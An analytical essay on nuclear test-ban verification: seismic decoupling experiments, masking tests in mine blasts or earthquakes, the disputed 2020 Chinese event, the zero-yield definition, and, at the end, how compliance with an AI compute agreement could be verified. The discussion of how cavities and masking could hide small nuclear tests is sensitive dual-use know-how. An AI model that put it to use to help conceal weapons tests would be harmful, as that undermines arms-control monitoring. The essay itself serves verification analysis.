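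Latter did not think the COWBOY figure of 120 contradicted the prediction of 300. The prediction compared a cavity in salt with a tamped explosion in Nevada tuff, a rock made of volcanic ash, whereas COWBOY compared salt with salt. If tamped explosions made waves two or three times as strong in tuff as in salt, both figures could be right. Latter was correct that the two figures measured different things, but the "two or three" came from the gap between 300 and 120, so it was not independent evidence for the 300.

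Seismologists later reduced the COWBOY figure as well. Chemical explosives are much less efficient in a large cavity than when tamped, so part of the difference came from the explosives rather than the rock. Correcting for this gave a factor of about 70.

The first nuclear test of the theory took place in a Mississippi salt dome. In 1964 the United States fired SALMON, a tamped 5.3 kt device that left a stable cavity about 33 m across. In 1966 it fired STERLING, a 0.38 kt device, inside that cavity. The National Research Council gives a measured decoupling factor of 72, compared with about 125 calculated just before the test. No other nuclear explosion on record has come so close to full decoupling.

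| Experiment | Explosion | Cavity | Measured decoupling factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| COWBOY, 1959–60 | Chemical, 9–900 kg | Two spheres in salt, 3.7 and 9.1 m across | About 120, later corrected to about 70 |
| STERLING, 1966 | Nuclear, 0.38 kt | In salt, left by SALMON, about 33 m across | About 72 |
| Azgir, 1976 | Nuclear, 8–10 kt | In salt, left by a 64 kt explosion, about 74 m across | 12–15 |
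| MILL YARD, 1985 | Nuclear, very small | Hemisphere in tuff, radius about 11 m | About 70, but disputed |
| Soviet limestone experiments | Chemical | Elongated, like tunnels | About 5–10 |

The MILL YARD test is weak evidence for a factor of 70. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that factor in 1988, but noted that the tamped explosion used for comparison was about 100 times larger and in a different place. The National Research Council considers the true factor uncertain. The limestone figure comes from Kitov, who cites a 1997 analysis of Soviet data by John Murphy and colleagues. It suggests that the shape of the cavity matters, although the rock was different too. In hard rock generally, chemical explosions of up to about 10 tons have given factors of 20 to 40.

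### The overloaded cavity at Azgir

The Azgir explosion is especially informative because it was more than 20 times as large as STERLING and too large for its cavity. COWBOY had suggested that overloading a cavity might not weaken the muffling much. A 450 kg charge in the smaller sphere had put about 15 times too much pressure on the wall, but the muffling factor had fallen only to about 30. Latter concluded that a 20 kt device could go off in a cavity meant for 1 or 2 kt without the Geneva network detecting it. *The effect of plasticity on decoupling of underground explosions* (Latter, Martinelli and colleagues, 1960) predicted that overloaded salt cavities about a kilometer down would muffle explosions at least as well as COWBOY's had.

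The cavity at Azgir, in Kazakhstan, was about a kilometer down. Judging by SALMON and STERLING, a cavity in salt can fully decouple about a fourteenth of the yield that created it, or about 4.6 kt at Azgir. The device exploded there had only about twice that yield, yet the cavity reduced the seismic signal by a factor of just 12 to 15. Computer models adjusted to match STERLING gave a factor of 50 to 65. Azgir is only one explosion, but it is the only good measurement of a nuclear explosion above 1 kt in a cavity, and it is strong evidence against the idea that a tester could safely use a cavity too small for full decoupling.

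Observers outside the Soviet Union probably detected this explosion, although Kitov writes that the cavity hid it from them. The National Research Council gives a magnitude of 4.06 and reports that many stations in Europe and Asia, and some as far away as Canada, recorded the explosion well. News reports at the time also described it as a decoupled nuclear test.

### What a factor of 70 means

Latter, the Berkner panel, the Office of Technology Assessment and the National Research Council give their factors as amplitude ratios, which compare the low-frequency waves from a tamped explosion with those from an explosion of the same yield in a cavity. Kitov refers to "seismic efficiency" without defining the limestone factor, but it is most likely an amplitude ratio too.

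A decoupling factor of 70 lowers the magnitude by log₁₀ 70, or about 1.85. Latter's factor of 300 would have lowered it by about 2.5. The tamped 64 kt explosion at Azgir in 1971 had a magnitude of 6.06. If amplitude is proportional to yield, a tamped 1 kt explosion there would have a magnitude of about 4.25, and full decoupling would reduce that to 2.4. A fully decoupled 10 kt explosion would have a magnitude of 3.4.

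People often treat the amplitude ratio as a yield ratio and say that a decoupled 1 kt explosion looks like a tamped one of about 14 tonnes. That works only if a tenfold increase in yield raises the magnitude by a full unit, as the National Research Council assumes for these small explosions. In the Nevada formula for larger tests, the same increase raises the magnitude by only 0.81 units. A drop of 1.85 units would then correspond to a factor of about 190 in yield, so applying that formula to small explosions would greatly exaggerate what a cavity can hide.

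People more often exaggerate by applying STERLING's factor to explosions of any size. The National Research Council rejects as "doubly false" the claim that a cavity could make a 70 kt test look like 1 kt and that the CTBT's network would then miss it. It says that nobody could fully decouple 70 kt, and that the network would confidently detect the signal of a 1 kt explosion.

### Why muffling is weaker at high frequencies

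A tamped explosion breaks the rock far beyond the device, so it acts as a large source, and large sources produce relatively little high-frequency vibration. A decoupled explosion acts as a smaller source. Its low-frequency waves are much weaker, but its spectrum stays level up to a higher frequency, so the two explosions differ less at high frequencies.

In theory, the muffling factor at high frequencies should be roughly the cube root of the factor at low frequencies, so a factor of 70 would fall to about 4. Measurements from SALMON and STERLING, scaled to a yield of 1 kt, support the general idea that muffling is weaker at high frequencies. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the factor starts to fall at 6 to 8 vibrations a second and is down to about 7 at 20, above which the instruments that recorded SALMON were not reliable. A calculation in the National Research Council's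 report gives a slower decline, to 30 at 15 vibrations a second and 10 at 25.

Monitors can use this only if the high-frequency waves reach their instruments, which is another reason regional stations matter so much. These stations often record up to 20 vibrations a second from most of Russia, from the areas around the Chinese and Indian test sites, and from all of North Korea. The Geneva network of 1958 would have relied mainly on stations more than 2,000 km away, which record little above one vibration a second. Latter's theory was therefore a more serious problem for that network than it is for today's.

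### Why many analysts doubt the method above a kiloton

Latter wrote in 1960 that engineers considered it feasible to build cavities for explosions of 100 kt. By 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment no longer found decoupling credible above 10 kt. In 2012 the National Research Council concluded that even tests of 1 to 10 kt with decoupling factors of 50 to 100 were not credible for the countries that concerned the United States, and that existing monitoring would probably detect them.

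One reason is geology. Every measured factor near 70 for a nuclear explosion, apart from the doubtful one for MILL YARD, comes from salt, and the Russian, Chinese, Indian and Pakistani test sites have no thick salt. North Korea has no known salt deposits. A tamped explosion can make a cavity in salt, but it must be 14 to 20 times as large as the test the cavity is meant to hide, so monitors know the location of every useful cavity made this way. Lynn Sykes counted eight cavities from Soviet explosions that could fully decouple 1 kt or more, and the largest could decouple about 4 kt. All eight are in Kazakhstan or Uzbekistan, so Russia lost them when the Soviet Union broke up. Cavities in salt also don't necessarily last. Soviet engineers used 15 nuclear explosions north of Astrakhan in the 1980s to make cavities for storing gas products, and most or all of them closed within several years.

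Companies create very large cavities in salt by dissolving it with water, but no country is known to have fired a nuclear device in one. The work takes many months, uses around seven cubic meters of fresh water for each cubic meter of salt, and leaves enormous amounts of brine to dispose of. In hard rock, miners would have to dig out the whole volume and dispose of the rubble without being detected by satellite. The National Research Council expects serious construction difficulties in hard rock from about 0.5 kt upward. Earthquakes are rare in most salt regions, so even a small event there would attract attention.

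A cavity also makes it harder to keep radioactive gas in the ground. A fully decoupled explosion is meant to leave the rock undamaged, so it neither traps debris in molten rock nor squeezes cracks shut. Testers would therefore get little help from the containment methods developed for ordinary tests. Cracks and joints in hard rock can give gas a path to the surface, and a long, tunnel-shaped cavity has more wall area through which it can escape. Monitors might detect radioactive xenon from a test even if they missed its seismic signal.

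Another risk is that the yield turns out larger than expected, particularly when a country tests a new design. Azgir gives a rough idea of the effect. Assuming the cavity reduced the signal by a factor of 70, a 4.6 kt explosion there would have made the same signal as a tamped explosion of about 66 tonnes. The actual explosion had about twice that yield and matched a tamped explosion of roughly 650 tonnes, so doubling the yield made the signal about ten times as large. If a cavity is far too small, the explosion can even make a stronger signal than a tamped one, because less of its energy goes into melting rock.

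A weapons program usually needs more than one test. Each explosion could make the cavity leak or collapse, and several seismic events at one spot look more suspicious than one.

None of these arguments proves that nobody has succeeded, since a perfectly hidden test would leave no evidence. But the two proposed examples are not very convincing. In 1995 an analyst named Turnbull claimed that the Soviet Union had conducted evasive explosions in mines in 1972 and 1979. Both were legal at the time. The National Research Council found that 47 stations had recorded the first, a 2.1 kt explosion on the Kola Peninsula, at magnitude 4.6, so the mine had not muffled it. The second, a 0.3 kt explosion in a Ukrainian coal mine, had a magnitude of 3.3 and appears in the records of the Norwegian array. Its signal was about three times weaker than it would have been in hard rock, which the mine's soft rock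 can explain. However, the seismologists who calculated that magnitude published their work only after *The New York Times* reported the explosion in 1992, 13 years after it happened, which suggests that an explosion can be in the records for years before anyone recognizes it as nuclear.

### Why low yields remain a problem

The doubts are much weaker below about a kiloton, because a smaller cavity is easier to dig and conceal and less likely to fail. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment thought that decoupling might be possible at these yields in granite and other rocks as well as in salt. It found "no convincing evidence" that a network could confidently identify such explosions, even with many stations inside the country. Kitov still argues that a state could hide about 1 kt from seismologists, though he adds that gas seeping through hard rock might reveal the test.

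Seismologists can detect very small signals in the places they watch most closely. The National Research Council notes that a fully decoupled 1 kt test at Novaya Zemlya would produce a seismic signal like that of a tamped test of about 15 tons, which the international network can detect there. In northeastern China, stations about 300 km away have picked up chemical explosions of only one or two tons. But the international network's usual detection limit is much higher, at least 90 tonnes even in the better-covered regions, so a fully decoupled 1 kt test could go undetected in most places.

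Monitors who detected the test would also have to show that the signal came from an explosion. By 2002 seismologists had shown that they could separate explosions from earthquakes in many regions down to a magnitude of about 3, but a magnitude of 2.4 is below that level. The National Research Council makes a good case that a government could not count on hiding a 1 kt test, but monitors might not be able to prove that the test had taken place.

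For hard rock, the same report suggests that a government worried about being caught would count on a cavity to reduce the seismic signal by a factor of only 10 to 20, and would stay below 0.5 kt. How much this matters depends on what a state could learn from such tests, which is a question for weapons experts rather than seismologists. A state with long testing experience would be better able to contain the explosion and use the results.

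### Hiding behind mine blasts and earthquakes

A tester could also try to mask the signal with a larger one. Mine blasts would do this poorly, although a mine provides an excuse for both digging and explosions. Large blasts can involve thousands of tons of chemical explosive, but the charges are set off in sequence (ripple firing), so the P-waves are only about as strong as those from a single small charge, and the sudden release of a nuclear explosion stands out.

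A 1993 study by Smith, cited by the National Research Council, combined recordings of mine blasts with recordings of single explosions. Smith concluded that a single explosion hidden in a mine blast could be no more than about 10% of the total charge. The largest routine mine events have magnitudes of about 3.9, equivalent to a single tamped explosion of 200 to 600 tons, so the National Research Council calculates that they could mask 20 to 60 tons. Its summary gives a higher limit of "a few hundred tons" for the very largest blasts. Mines that produce such strong signals are also among the places seismologists have studied most, and there are many earlier blasts to compare with a new one.

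Masking is more worrying when combined with decoupling. The Office of Technology Assessment thought a tester might decouple a nuclear explosion of a few kilotons and pass off the weak signal as a large industrial explosion. It suggested a treaty could require advance notice of large industrial blasts and allow inspections. The CTBT includes a milder measure that encourages states to report chemical explosions above 300 tons.

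Hiding a nuclear test in the waves of an earthquake is harder than it once was. In one Norwegian recording, the waves of a large earthquake in the eastern Soviet Union arrive about a minute before those of a Soviet test of roughly half a kiloton. The test is invisible at the usual low frequencies but shows up clearly when analysts keep only the higher ones. The tester would also need to keep a device in place, perhaps for years, until a large earthquake happened nearby. The National Research Council therefore considers this method unlikely to succeed. Carmichael's later experiments with overlapping earthquakes are a reason for more caution about that conclusion when tests are very small.

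### The 2026 experiment in P Tunnel

For decades after STERLING, governments and scientists cited decoupling as a main obstacle to a test ban but did little to measure it. On September 30, 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, conducted a decoupling experiment at its Nevada site. According to NNSA (2026), scientists set off chemical explosives with radioactive tracers in P Tunnel and recorded the results with seismometers, low-frequency sound sensors, electromagnetic sensors and gas samplers. The experiment was meant to check computer models and improve detection methods, particularly for decoupled explosions. The agency linked the work to China's alleged 2020 test. Its announcement did not give any measurements or the size of the charge.

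*A multi-Physics Experiment for Low-Yield Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Myers, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) describes the wider series, planned as three chemical explosions with identical charges in the same layered tuff. Scientists fired the first on October 18, 2023, with sand packed around the charge so that it was fully coupled to the rock. It was equivalent to 16.3 tons of TNT, according to the Seismological Society of America's *New Nevada Experiments Will Improve Monitoring of Nuclear Explosions* (2024), and seismometers at least 300 km away recorded it. The second, planned for 2026, was to be fully decoupled in a hemispherical chamber with a radius of 11 m. The third, planned for 2027, is to be partly decoupled in a chamber about a twentieth as large. NNSA did not say which experiment it had carried out, but the date and description fit the second.

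If so, the results should allow a cleaner comparison than any of the earlier nuclear experiments. STERLING was 14 times smaller than SALMON, so scientists had to scale one explosion to the other's size before comparing them. Using equal charges in nearby parts of the same tunnel complex makes most of that correction unnecessary. The third shot should also show how quickly the muffling fails when a cavity is too small, the question Azgir raised.

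The series shares one of COWBOY's weaknesses, which is that chemical explosives behave differently from nuclear ones in a cavity. Its charges are also tiny compared with a kiloton. If the chamber reduced the signal by a factor of 70, the second explosion would have produced the same seismic signal as a tamped charge of about 230 kg. The tracers may be as useful as the seismic data. Myers and colleagues plan to compare how gas moves through the rock after each explosion, a comparison nobody has made before at this scale.

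## Judging events that the evidence cannot settle

For events below about a kiloton, monitors will sometimes record a signal that could have come from either an explosion or an earthquake. Governments still have to decide whether to ignore it, ask for an explanation or accuse someone of cheating.

### Missed tests and false alarms

If analysts treat weaker evidence as suspicious, they will miss fewer tests but also suspect more earthquakes and mine blasts. Suppose that for every hidden test near a site, there are 1,000 harmless events of similar size. The table compares three rules for raising an alarm, using invented error rates.

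| Rule | Chance of flagging the test | Harmless events flagged | Chance that a given alarm is the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | 50 | 2% |
| Middle | 80% | 10 | 7% |
| Strict | 50% | 1 | 33% |

The last column follows from Bayes's theorem. Under the strict rule, analysts can expect two false alarms for every true one, so an alarm has a one-in-three chance of being a test. Most alarms are false under all three rules because hidden tests are so rare. An alarm is more likely to be real under the strict rule, but that strictness also means missing half the tests.

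Other evidence can change the odds considerably. If the middle rule has raised an alarm, and satellite photographs also show something 20 times as likely around the time of a test as at other times, the chance of a test rises from 7% to about 62%. Prior beliefs also matter. An official with secret reports of a testing program might expect ten tests per 1,000 harmless events instead of one, and would put the chance at 44% from the alarm alone. Two analysts can therefore disagree about the same recording without either having made a mistake.

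The harm a false alarm does depends on how the government responds to it. A mistaken request for an inspection wastes some money and annoys the host country, while a mistaken public accusation can damage a treaty and make later accusations harder to believe. A government can therefore reasonably request an inspection on much weaker evidence than it would need to announce a violation.

False alarms can also start outside governments. Social media users claimed that two seismic events in northern Iran in late 2024 were secret nuclear tests. According to Rudaw, Floyd told reporters in April 2026 that the CTBTO had analyzed both events and found them entirely consistent with earthquakes.

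### How sure does a government have to be?

Some critics of test bans want certainty that no test could escape detection, which no network can provide. American governments since the 1980s have usually asked for "effective" verification instead. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, told senators during 1988 hearings on a missile treaty that this meant the United States should be able to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit.

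By this standard, the importance of a missed test depends on what the tester could learn from it. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, summarizes what the National Research Council concluded about this in 2012:

- An experiment that barely starts a growing chain reaction helps with safety, some problems in computer codes and a few simple fission designs.
- A test below 100 tons can also help a state develop low-yield fission weapons without boosting, which is the use of a little fusion fuel to increase the yield.
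- A test between 100 tons and 1 kt can help it improve implosion designs, validate some untested ones and try out compact weapons.

The CTBTO usually gives its detection threshold as 500 tons, which falls within the last range. Tests of 100 to 500 tons are therefore the most difficult case, since they could improve a weapon and might go undetected where the network is least sensitive.

The value of a test also depends on who conducts it. China has declared only 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, so China probably has more to learn from each additional one. A standard based on military significance is still more practical than one that requires certainty, but it leaves room for dispute, because officials who dislike a treaty can call almost any violation significant and its supporters can call almost any violation insignificant.

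### The Kara Sea event of 1997

On August 16, 1997, eleven months after the CTBT opened for signature, seismometers recorded an event of about magnitude 3.3 near Novaya Zemlya. American officials suspected a Russian nuclear test, partly because they had seen activity at the test site. They asked Russia for an explanation, and Russia said the event was an earthquake.

Seismologists outside government could check this because several stations in the region shared their data. The arrival times put the event under the Kara Sea, roughly 130 km from the test site, and a smaller event followed about four hours later, as an aftershock might. Paul Richards and Won-Young Kim of Columbia University also used recordings from a station in northern Finland to compare the event with the last Soviet test at Novaya Zemlya, in 1990. The 1990 test had produced a strong P-wave and a weak S-wave, but the 1997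 event produced a strong S-wave. In November the CIA announced that the event had not been nuclear.

The activity at the site was weaker evidence than it seemed, because Russia was also preparing experiments there that the treaty allows. Officials took almost three months to withdraw the suspicion, although much of the evidence against it came from stations whose data were already open. It helped that seismologists could locate the event well enough to separate it from the test site, and that the same station had recorded a known test. The signal near China's test site in 2020 was about 3.5 times weaker, and nobody has yet published as clear a comparison of it.

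### The signal of June 22, 2020

On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests. He said that one took place on June 22, 2020, and that China had used decoupling to hide its tests. According to Liang, this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the CTBT. The treaty is not in force, but its signatories must still avoid defeating its purpose. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) notes that in 2016 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including China, agreed that a nuclear test would defeat that purpose.

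The same day, the CTBTO (2026) stated that its network had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test at the time in question, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this. On February 17, the CTBTO said it had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 UTC, but could not determine their cause from its data alone. The statements are compatible, because an event can be too weak to classify, but the first was easy to misread to mean there had been no signal.

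Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the American case in more detail on February 17. A station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 720 km from the Lop Nor test site, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, according to NPR.

NORSAR found the signal independently and was much less certain. In a press release on February 19, quoted by Liang, it warned that earthquakes can also show strong P-waves compared with their S-waves, especially when analysts have only one good station. A fault sends out waves unevenly, so a station in the wrong direction may record an unusually weak S-wave. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the American charge.

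The CTBTO also published approximate coordinates. The two points are about 59 km apart, and both are roughly 100 km from the area where China conducted its underground tests. That distance would count against a test there if the coordinates were accurate, but locations based on such weak signals can be wrong by tens of kilometers or more. NORSAR also warned that the position was poorly constrained.

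The 12-second interval between the two events doesn't settle the question either. Two signals can come from an explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity, or from two ordinary earthquakes, according to Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026). SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis from a German foreign policy institute, treats both events as explosions in one passage but refers to a collapse in another. It says that the pattern fits neither natural earthquakes nor typical mine blasts, a stronger claim than the CTBTO or NORSAR made. A collapse would also fit slightly poorly with successful decoupling, which works best when the explosion leaves the rock around the cavity undamaged.

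Researchers who looked for other public evidence found little. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared photographs of the northern tunnel area taken on March 26 and June 25, 2020, and saw no significant changes. They noted that China might have used another part of the site, or that a test in a tunnel might have left no visible signs.

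Kitov's three-day search by waveform matching doesn't answer the question either. Twelve of its 30 unreviewed events fell on June 22, but Kitov did not single out the signal at 9:18. He suspected that most of the 30 came from mining and other industry, because 20 of them occurred between 6:00 and 15:00 UTC. The templates came from the CTBTO's bulletin, and the catalogue Kitov used begins in 2003, seven years after China's last declared test, so the search probably had no nuclear explosion to match against. Two experts at Livermore, quoted by Liang, wrote in 2020 that templates from known test sites might let the network detect explosions of a few tons. Comparing the 2020 signal with recordings of Chinese tests from the 1990s would therefore be more informative.

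The official bulletin lists only one event for the same area and days. It had a magnitude of 3.87 and occurred 80 minutes after the disputed signal, far from the test site. Kitov considers it too strong to be mistaken for the alleged test.

### How large would the explosion have been?

The published estimates differ mostly because they assume different kinds of explosion. *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (Ford, 2026) reports that Yeaw's figure was for a nuclear device packed tightly in hard rock. Ben Dando, the NORSAR seismologist interviewed by NPR, considered explosions with and without a cavity. Christopher Wright, an independent analyst quoted by Science, considered a chemical explosion.

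| Estimate by | Assumed explosion | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Yeaw | Nuclear, packed in hard rock | 10 tons |
| Dando | Nuclear, without a large cavity | Perhaps tens of tons |
| Wright | Chemical | A few to several tons |
| SWP | Nuclear, with signal reduced 20–40 times | 200–400 tons |
| Dando | Nuclear, in a large cavity | Perhaps hundreds of tons, or even 1 kt |

The estimates that assume no cavity are reasonable. The National Academy of Sciences found that magnitude 3 corresponds to about 30 tonnes in hard rock, so magnitude 2.75 would correspond to about 17 tonnes.

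SWP argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tons strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments are smaller. But this argument is circular. The yield is that large only if the explosion took place in a cavity, which the seismic evidence does not show. Without a cavity, the yield is about 10 tons. Anyone who assumes a cavity because they think China was hiding a nuclear test can't then use the larger yield as evidence that the explosion was nuclear.

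The factor of 20 to 40 is at least more suitable than the factor of about 70 measured in salt. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that Lop Nor is well suited to decoupling because it lies in a salt lake, but Liang points out that China tested there in granite and other rock.

The better case for the American accusation comes from outside seismology. Ford, who once held DiNanno's post, finds the accusation highly credible. Ford notes that DiNanno also said China was preparing tests with planned yields in the hundreds of tons. Officials could not have learned of those plans from a seismometer, so they presumably had other intelligence, perhaps intercepted conversations or photographs of equipment. Ford's experience makes this argument worth taking seriously, but Ford also supports small American nuclear tests. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether there was any evidence beyond the seismic readings.

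China denies the accusation. Its ambassador in Geneva, Shen Jian, called it a pretext for American tests, according to Newsday. The Chinese government may be able to support its denial, because its earthquake agency runs a large network of seismometers close enough to have recorded the event better than more distant stations. Paul Richards told Science that other countries should encourage China to share relevant data. China's refusal so far is only weak evidence of guilt, since it keeps most of these recordings from outsiders anyway.

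The public evidence therefore shows that something shook the ground and that an explosion is a reasonable explanation, but not that any explosion was nuclear. American officials may have good grounds for saying it was, but nobody outside the government can check them. An inspection in 2020 could have looked for the radioactive gases xenon-133 and argon-37 in the soil. By February 2026 both would have decayed to practically nothing, although inspectors could still search for an underground cavity or drill for long-lived radioactive material.

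### What "zero yield" means

A better recording might still not show whether China had broken the ban, because the CTBT prohibits nuclear explosions without defining them. The United States applies a "zero-yield" standard, which forbids any experiment with a supercritical chain reaction, however small. In a supercritical reaction, each splitting nucleus causes on average more than one other nucleus to split, so the reaction grows. In a subcritical reaction, the average is less than one and the reaction dies out. According to SWP, the United States has conducted 34 subcritical experiments since 1992, each releasing fission energy equivalent to about 0.1 milligrams of TNT.

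Some experiments, called "hydronuclear" tests, go only slightly beyond this limit. The reaction grows briefly but may release less energy than the chemical explosive that compresses the nuclear material. Soviet scientists conducted some weapons experiments in steel vessels called Kolbas, designed to contain a total energy equivalent to up to 50 kg of TNT, a ten-thousandth of the CTBTO's 500-tonne threshold. Distant seismometers would very probably not detect such an experiment, and even a good recording could not show whether the chain reaction had grown or died out.

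Experts also disagree about whether governments have accepted the American standard. A group of senior advisers to the CTBTO (2019) said that all signatories shared the zero-yield understanding. Rodgers and Bermudez argue that there is no agreed definition, and that the line is more political than technical. Robert Ashley, then head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, complained in May 2019 that China and Russia had weakened a joint statement that would have affirmed a common understanding. Both views can be partly right, because negotiators can share an interpretation without writing it into a treaty. But in 2026 China defended itself by saying that it had not tested at all, and did not claim that a small test would have been legal.

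A state might also cross the line for reasons other than developing new weapons. Designers want a warhead to be "one-point safe", meaning that it will produce almost no nuclear yield if its chemical explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a crash or a fire. Michigan Public (2026) describes safety tests of this kind as the benign explanation for China's alleged activity. SWP objects that 200 to 400 tons would be unusually high for a safety test. That is true of a successful test, but an American safety test, COULOMB-C, unexpectedly released 500 tons in December 1957, according to Rodgers and Bermudez. They therefore include an accident among the possible explanations for the 2020 event, if it was nuclear. An accident on that scale would still have been a nuclear explosion, but it would be poor evidence of a plan to develop new warheads.

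The United States has accused Russia of similar violations. In 2019 Ashley said that Russia was "probably" conducting low-yield nuclear tests, and the State Department has continued to say in its yearly compliance reports that Russia does not keep to its moratorium. These charges are harder for outsiders to assess than the one against China. Ashley did not name a particular explosion for seismologists to look for, and the alleged tests may have been too small to detect anyway. In the 1980s, outside seismologists could at least recalculate the yields of the Soviet tests that Washington called likely violations.

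### How suspicion became a reason to test

On October 30, 2025, President Trump wrote on social media that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programs. It was not clear what he meant. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, an episode of their arms control podcast, pointed out that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, tests nuclear devices. Russia had also just announced tests of a nuclear-powered missile and torpedo, so Trump might have been thinking of delivery systems. Statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not clarify his meaning. The energy secretary soon played down a return to nuclear explosions.

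More than three months later, DiNanno recalled Trump's announcement immediately before accusing China. Yeaw then said that the United States would no longer play on an uneven field. The public accusation came after Trump's order, so it cannot have caused the order, though Trump may have seen the intelligence earlier. The accusation gave supporters of testing a specific case to cite. Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, argues that a magnitude of 2.75 puts the Chinese event far beyond very small hydronuclear tests, but this holds only if the event was a nuclear test.

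Someone can believe the charge and still think the United States should not test. Ford thinks it should conduct small tests until its rivals convince it that they have stopped, because otherwise they will learn things that American designers do not. SWP, and Rodgers and Bermudez, reply that the United States already has by far the best test data and computer models, so its rivals would gain more if everyone resumed testing. Their argument is stronger against large tests than against the very small ones Ford has in mind, because it assumes that American restraint still holds the others back. But Ford's policy depends on Russia and China having tested. If they have not, it would remove much of their reason to refrain.

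States could also reduce the suspicion itself. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that they visit one another's test sites and agree on a definition of a nuclear test. Under President Biden, the United States invited observers from the other four permanent members of the Security Council to its Nevada site, but Russia and China declined, according to SWP. If the United States insists on testing, Rodgers and Bermudez would prefer an agreement that permits monitored tests with yields below about 500 tons. Monitors could check such a limit more easily than zero yield, but it would legalize much of the range in which the National Research Council thought a state could improve its weapons.

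By early December 2026 there were no reports that the United States had carried out the threat with a nuclear explosion. The September experiment in P Tunnel used only chemical explosives, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). North Korea's September 2017 test is the last nuclear test that any state has announced. According to official planning times cited by SWP, the US government could conduct a basic test within six to ten months of a decision, but a fully instrumented test would take 24 to 36 months.

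Russia has said it would answer an American test with its own measures. In November 2026 Mikhail Ulyanov, its representative to the International Atomic Energy Agency, urged nuclear powers to keep to their moratoriums but said it would be too optimistic to rule out renewed testing. *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global. Rusia amenință cu un răspuns proporțional* (Comănescu, 2026) reports both remarks. Even if governments test only in response to one another, one could respond to a false alarm and start a series of real tests.

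## What an AI agreement could measure

Seismic waves are useful for monitoring a test ban because the tester cannot avoid making them and they cross borders. A station in Norway could record a Soviet explosion without Soviet permission. Training an AI model produces no comparable signal, so an agreement on AI would have to measure something else.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. They give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20, which a treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it didn't. The two looked the same from outside, so inspectors used neutron detectors to tell them apart. No instrument can do this for AI, because researchers who study the inner workings of models can't yet show conclusively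 what a model will do. Negotiators would have to limit something measurable, such as training compute or a test score, and hope that it corresponds to the danger.

### How developers train a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives a simplified account of how developers make one. They build a large computer and use it to "pretrain" the model on an enormous collection of text, from which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Dwarkesh's *The sample efficiency black hole* puts the training text at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 times what a person hears and reads before adulthood.

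Developers then use other methods to bring out abilities that pretraining has left latent. In reinforcement learning, the most important of these, the model attempts a task hundreds or thousands of times, a checker picks out the successful attempts, and the developers train the model to produce more like them. Many models also reason at length before they answer, which takes extra computing every time somebody uses them.

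All of this runs on specialized chips, which fill data centers and consume a lot of electricity. As a rough example, suppose a training run takes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, each chip can do 10¹⁵ a second, and the chips do useful work 40% of the time. The run then needs about 2.9 million chip-days, or 30,000 chips for a little over three months. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site needs 45 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes.

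A government would struggle to hide a large AI data center completely. But its buildings and power lines look much the same whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into checking that a country used its declared chips as it claims and checking that it has no large undeclared collection of chips. Seismologists watching for secret tests mostly do the second kind of work. An AI monitor would have to do both, because large data centers do plenty of lawful work that could hide prohibited work.

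The report covers only computing that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. It proposes six layers of verification.

| Layer | What it checks | Access needed | What exists and what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chips' own records of what they did | Chips whose design both sides trust | Some features are already common; others need new designs, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
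| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips fits the declared work | Devices inside the data center that both sides have vetted | Developers still need suitable taps and a way to analyze the data; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Whether the declared work adds up to what the chips could have done, judging by power use, for example | Sensors in the data center, and a separate trusted computer to re-run samples of the work | Researchers still need tests for faked records, better models of power use and tamper-proof enclosures |
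| Whistleblower programs | Whether staff know of a violation | A safe way for staff to report | Ready to use, but everything depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Whether staff give consistent accounts | Permission to question staff | Has precedents, but some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Any part of the agreement | No consent from the other side | Exists already, but third parties can't easily check the findings |

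Baker and colleagues think that each layer, once complete, could verify compliance on its own, and that several together would make up for one another's weak points. But until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could probably get around the three layers that use equipment. The other three layers depend on people, and these share weak points. A government that entrusted a secret project to a small, loyal staff would defeat both the whistleblower program and the interviews.

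The equipment must also protect the host's secrets. Models, data and code are worth stealing, so the host must be sure that a tap or sensor reveals only whether the host followed the rules, and the visitor must be sure that the host cannot tamper with the device. Negotiators wanted much the same from the sealed seismic stations they discussed in 1962, although a seismometer reveals far less about its host.

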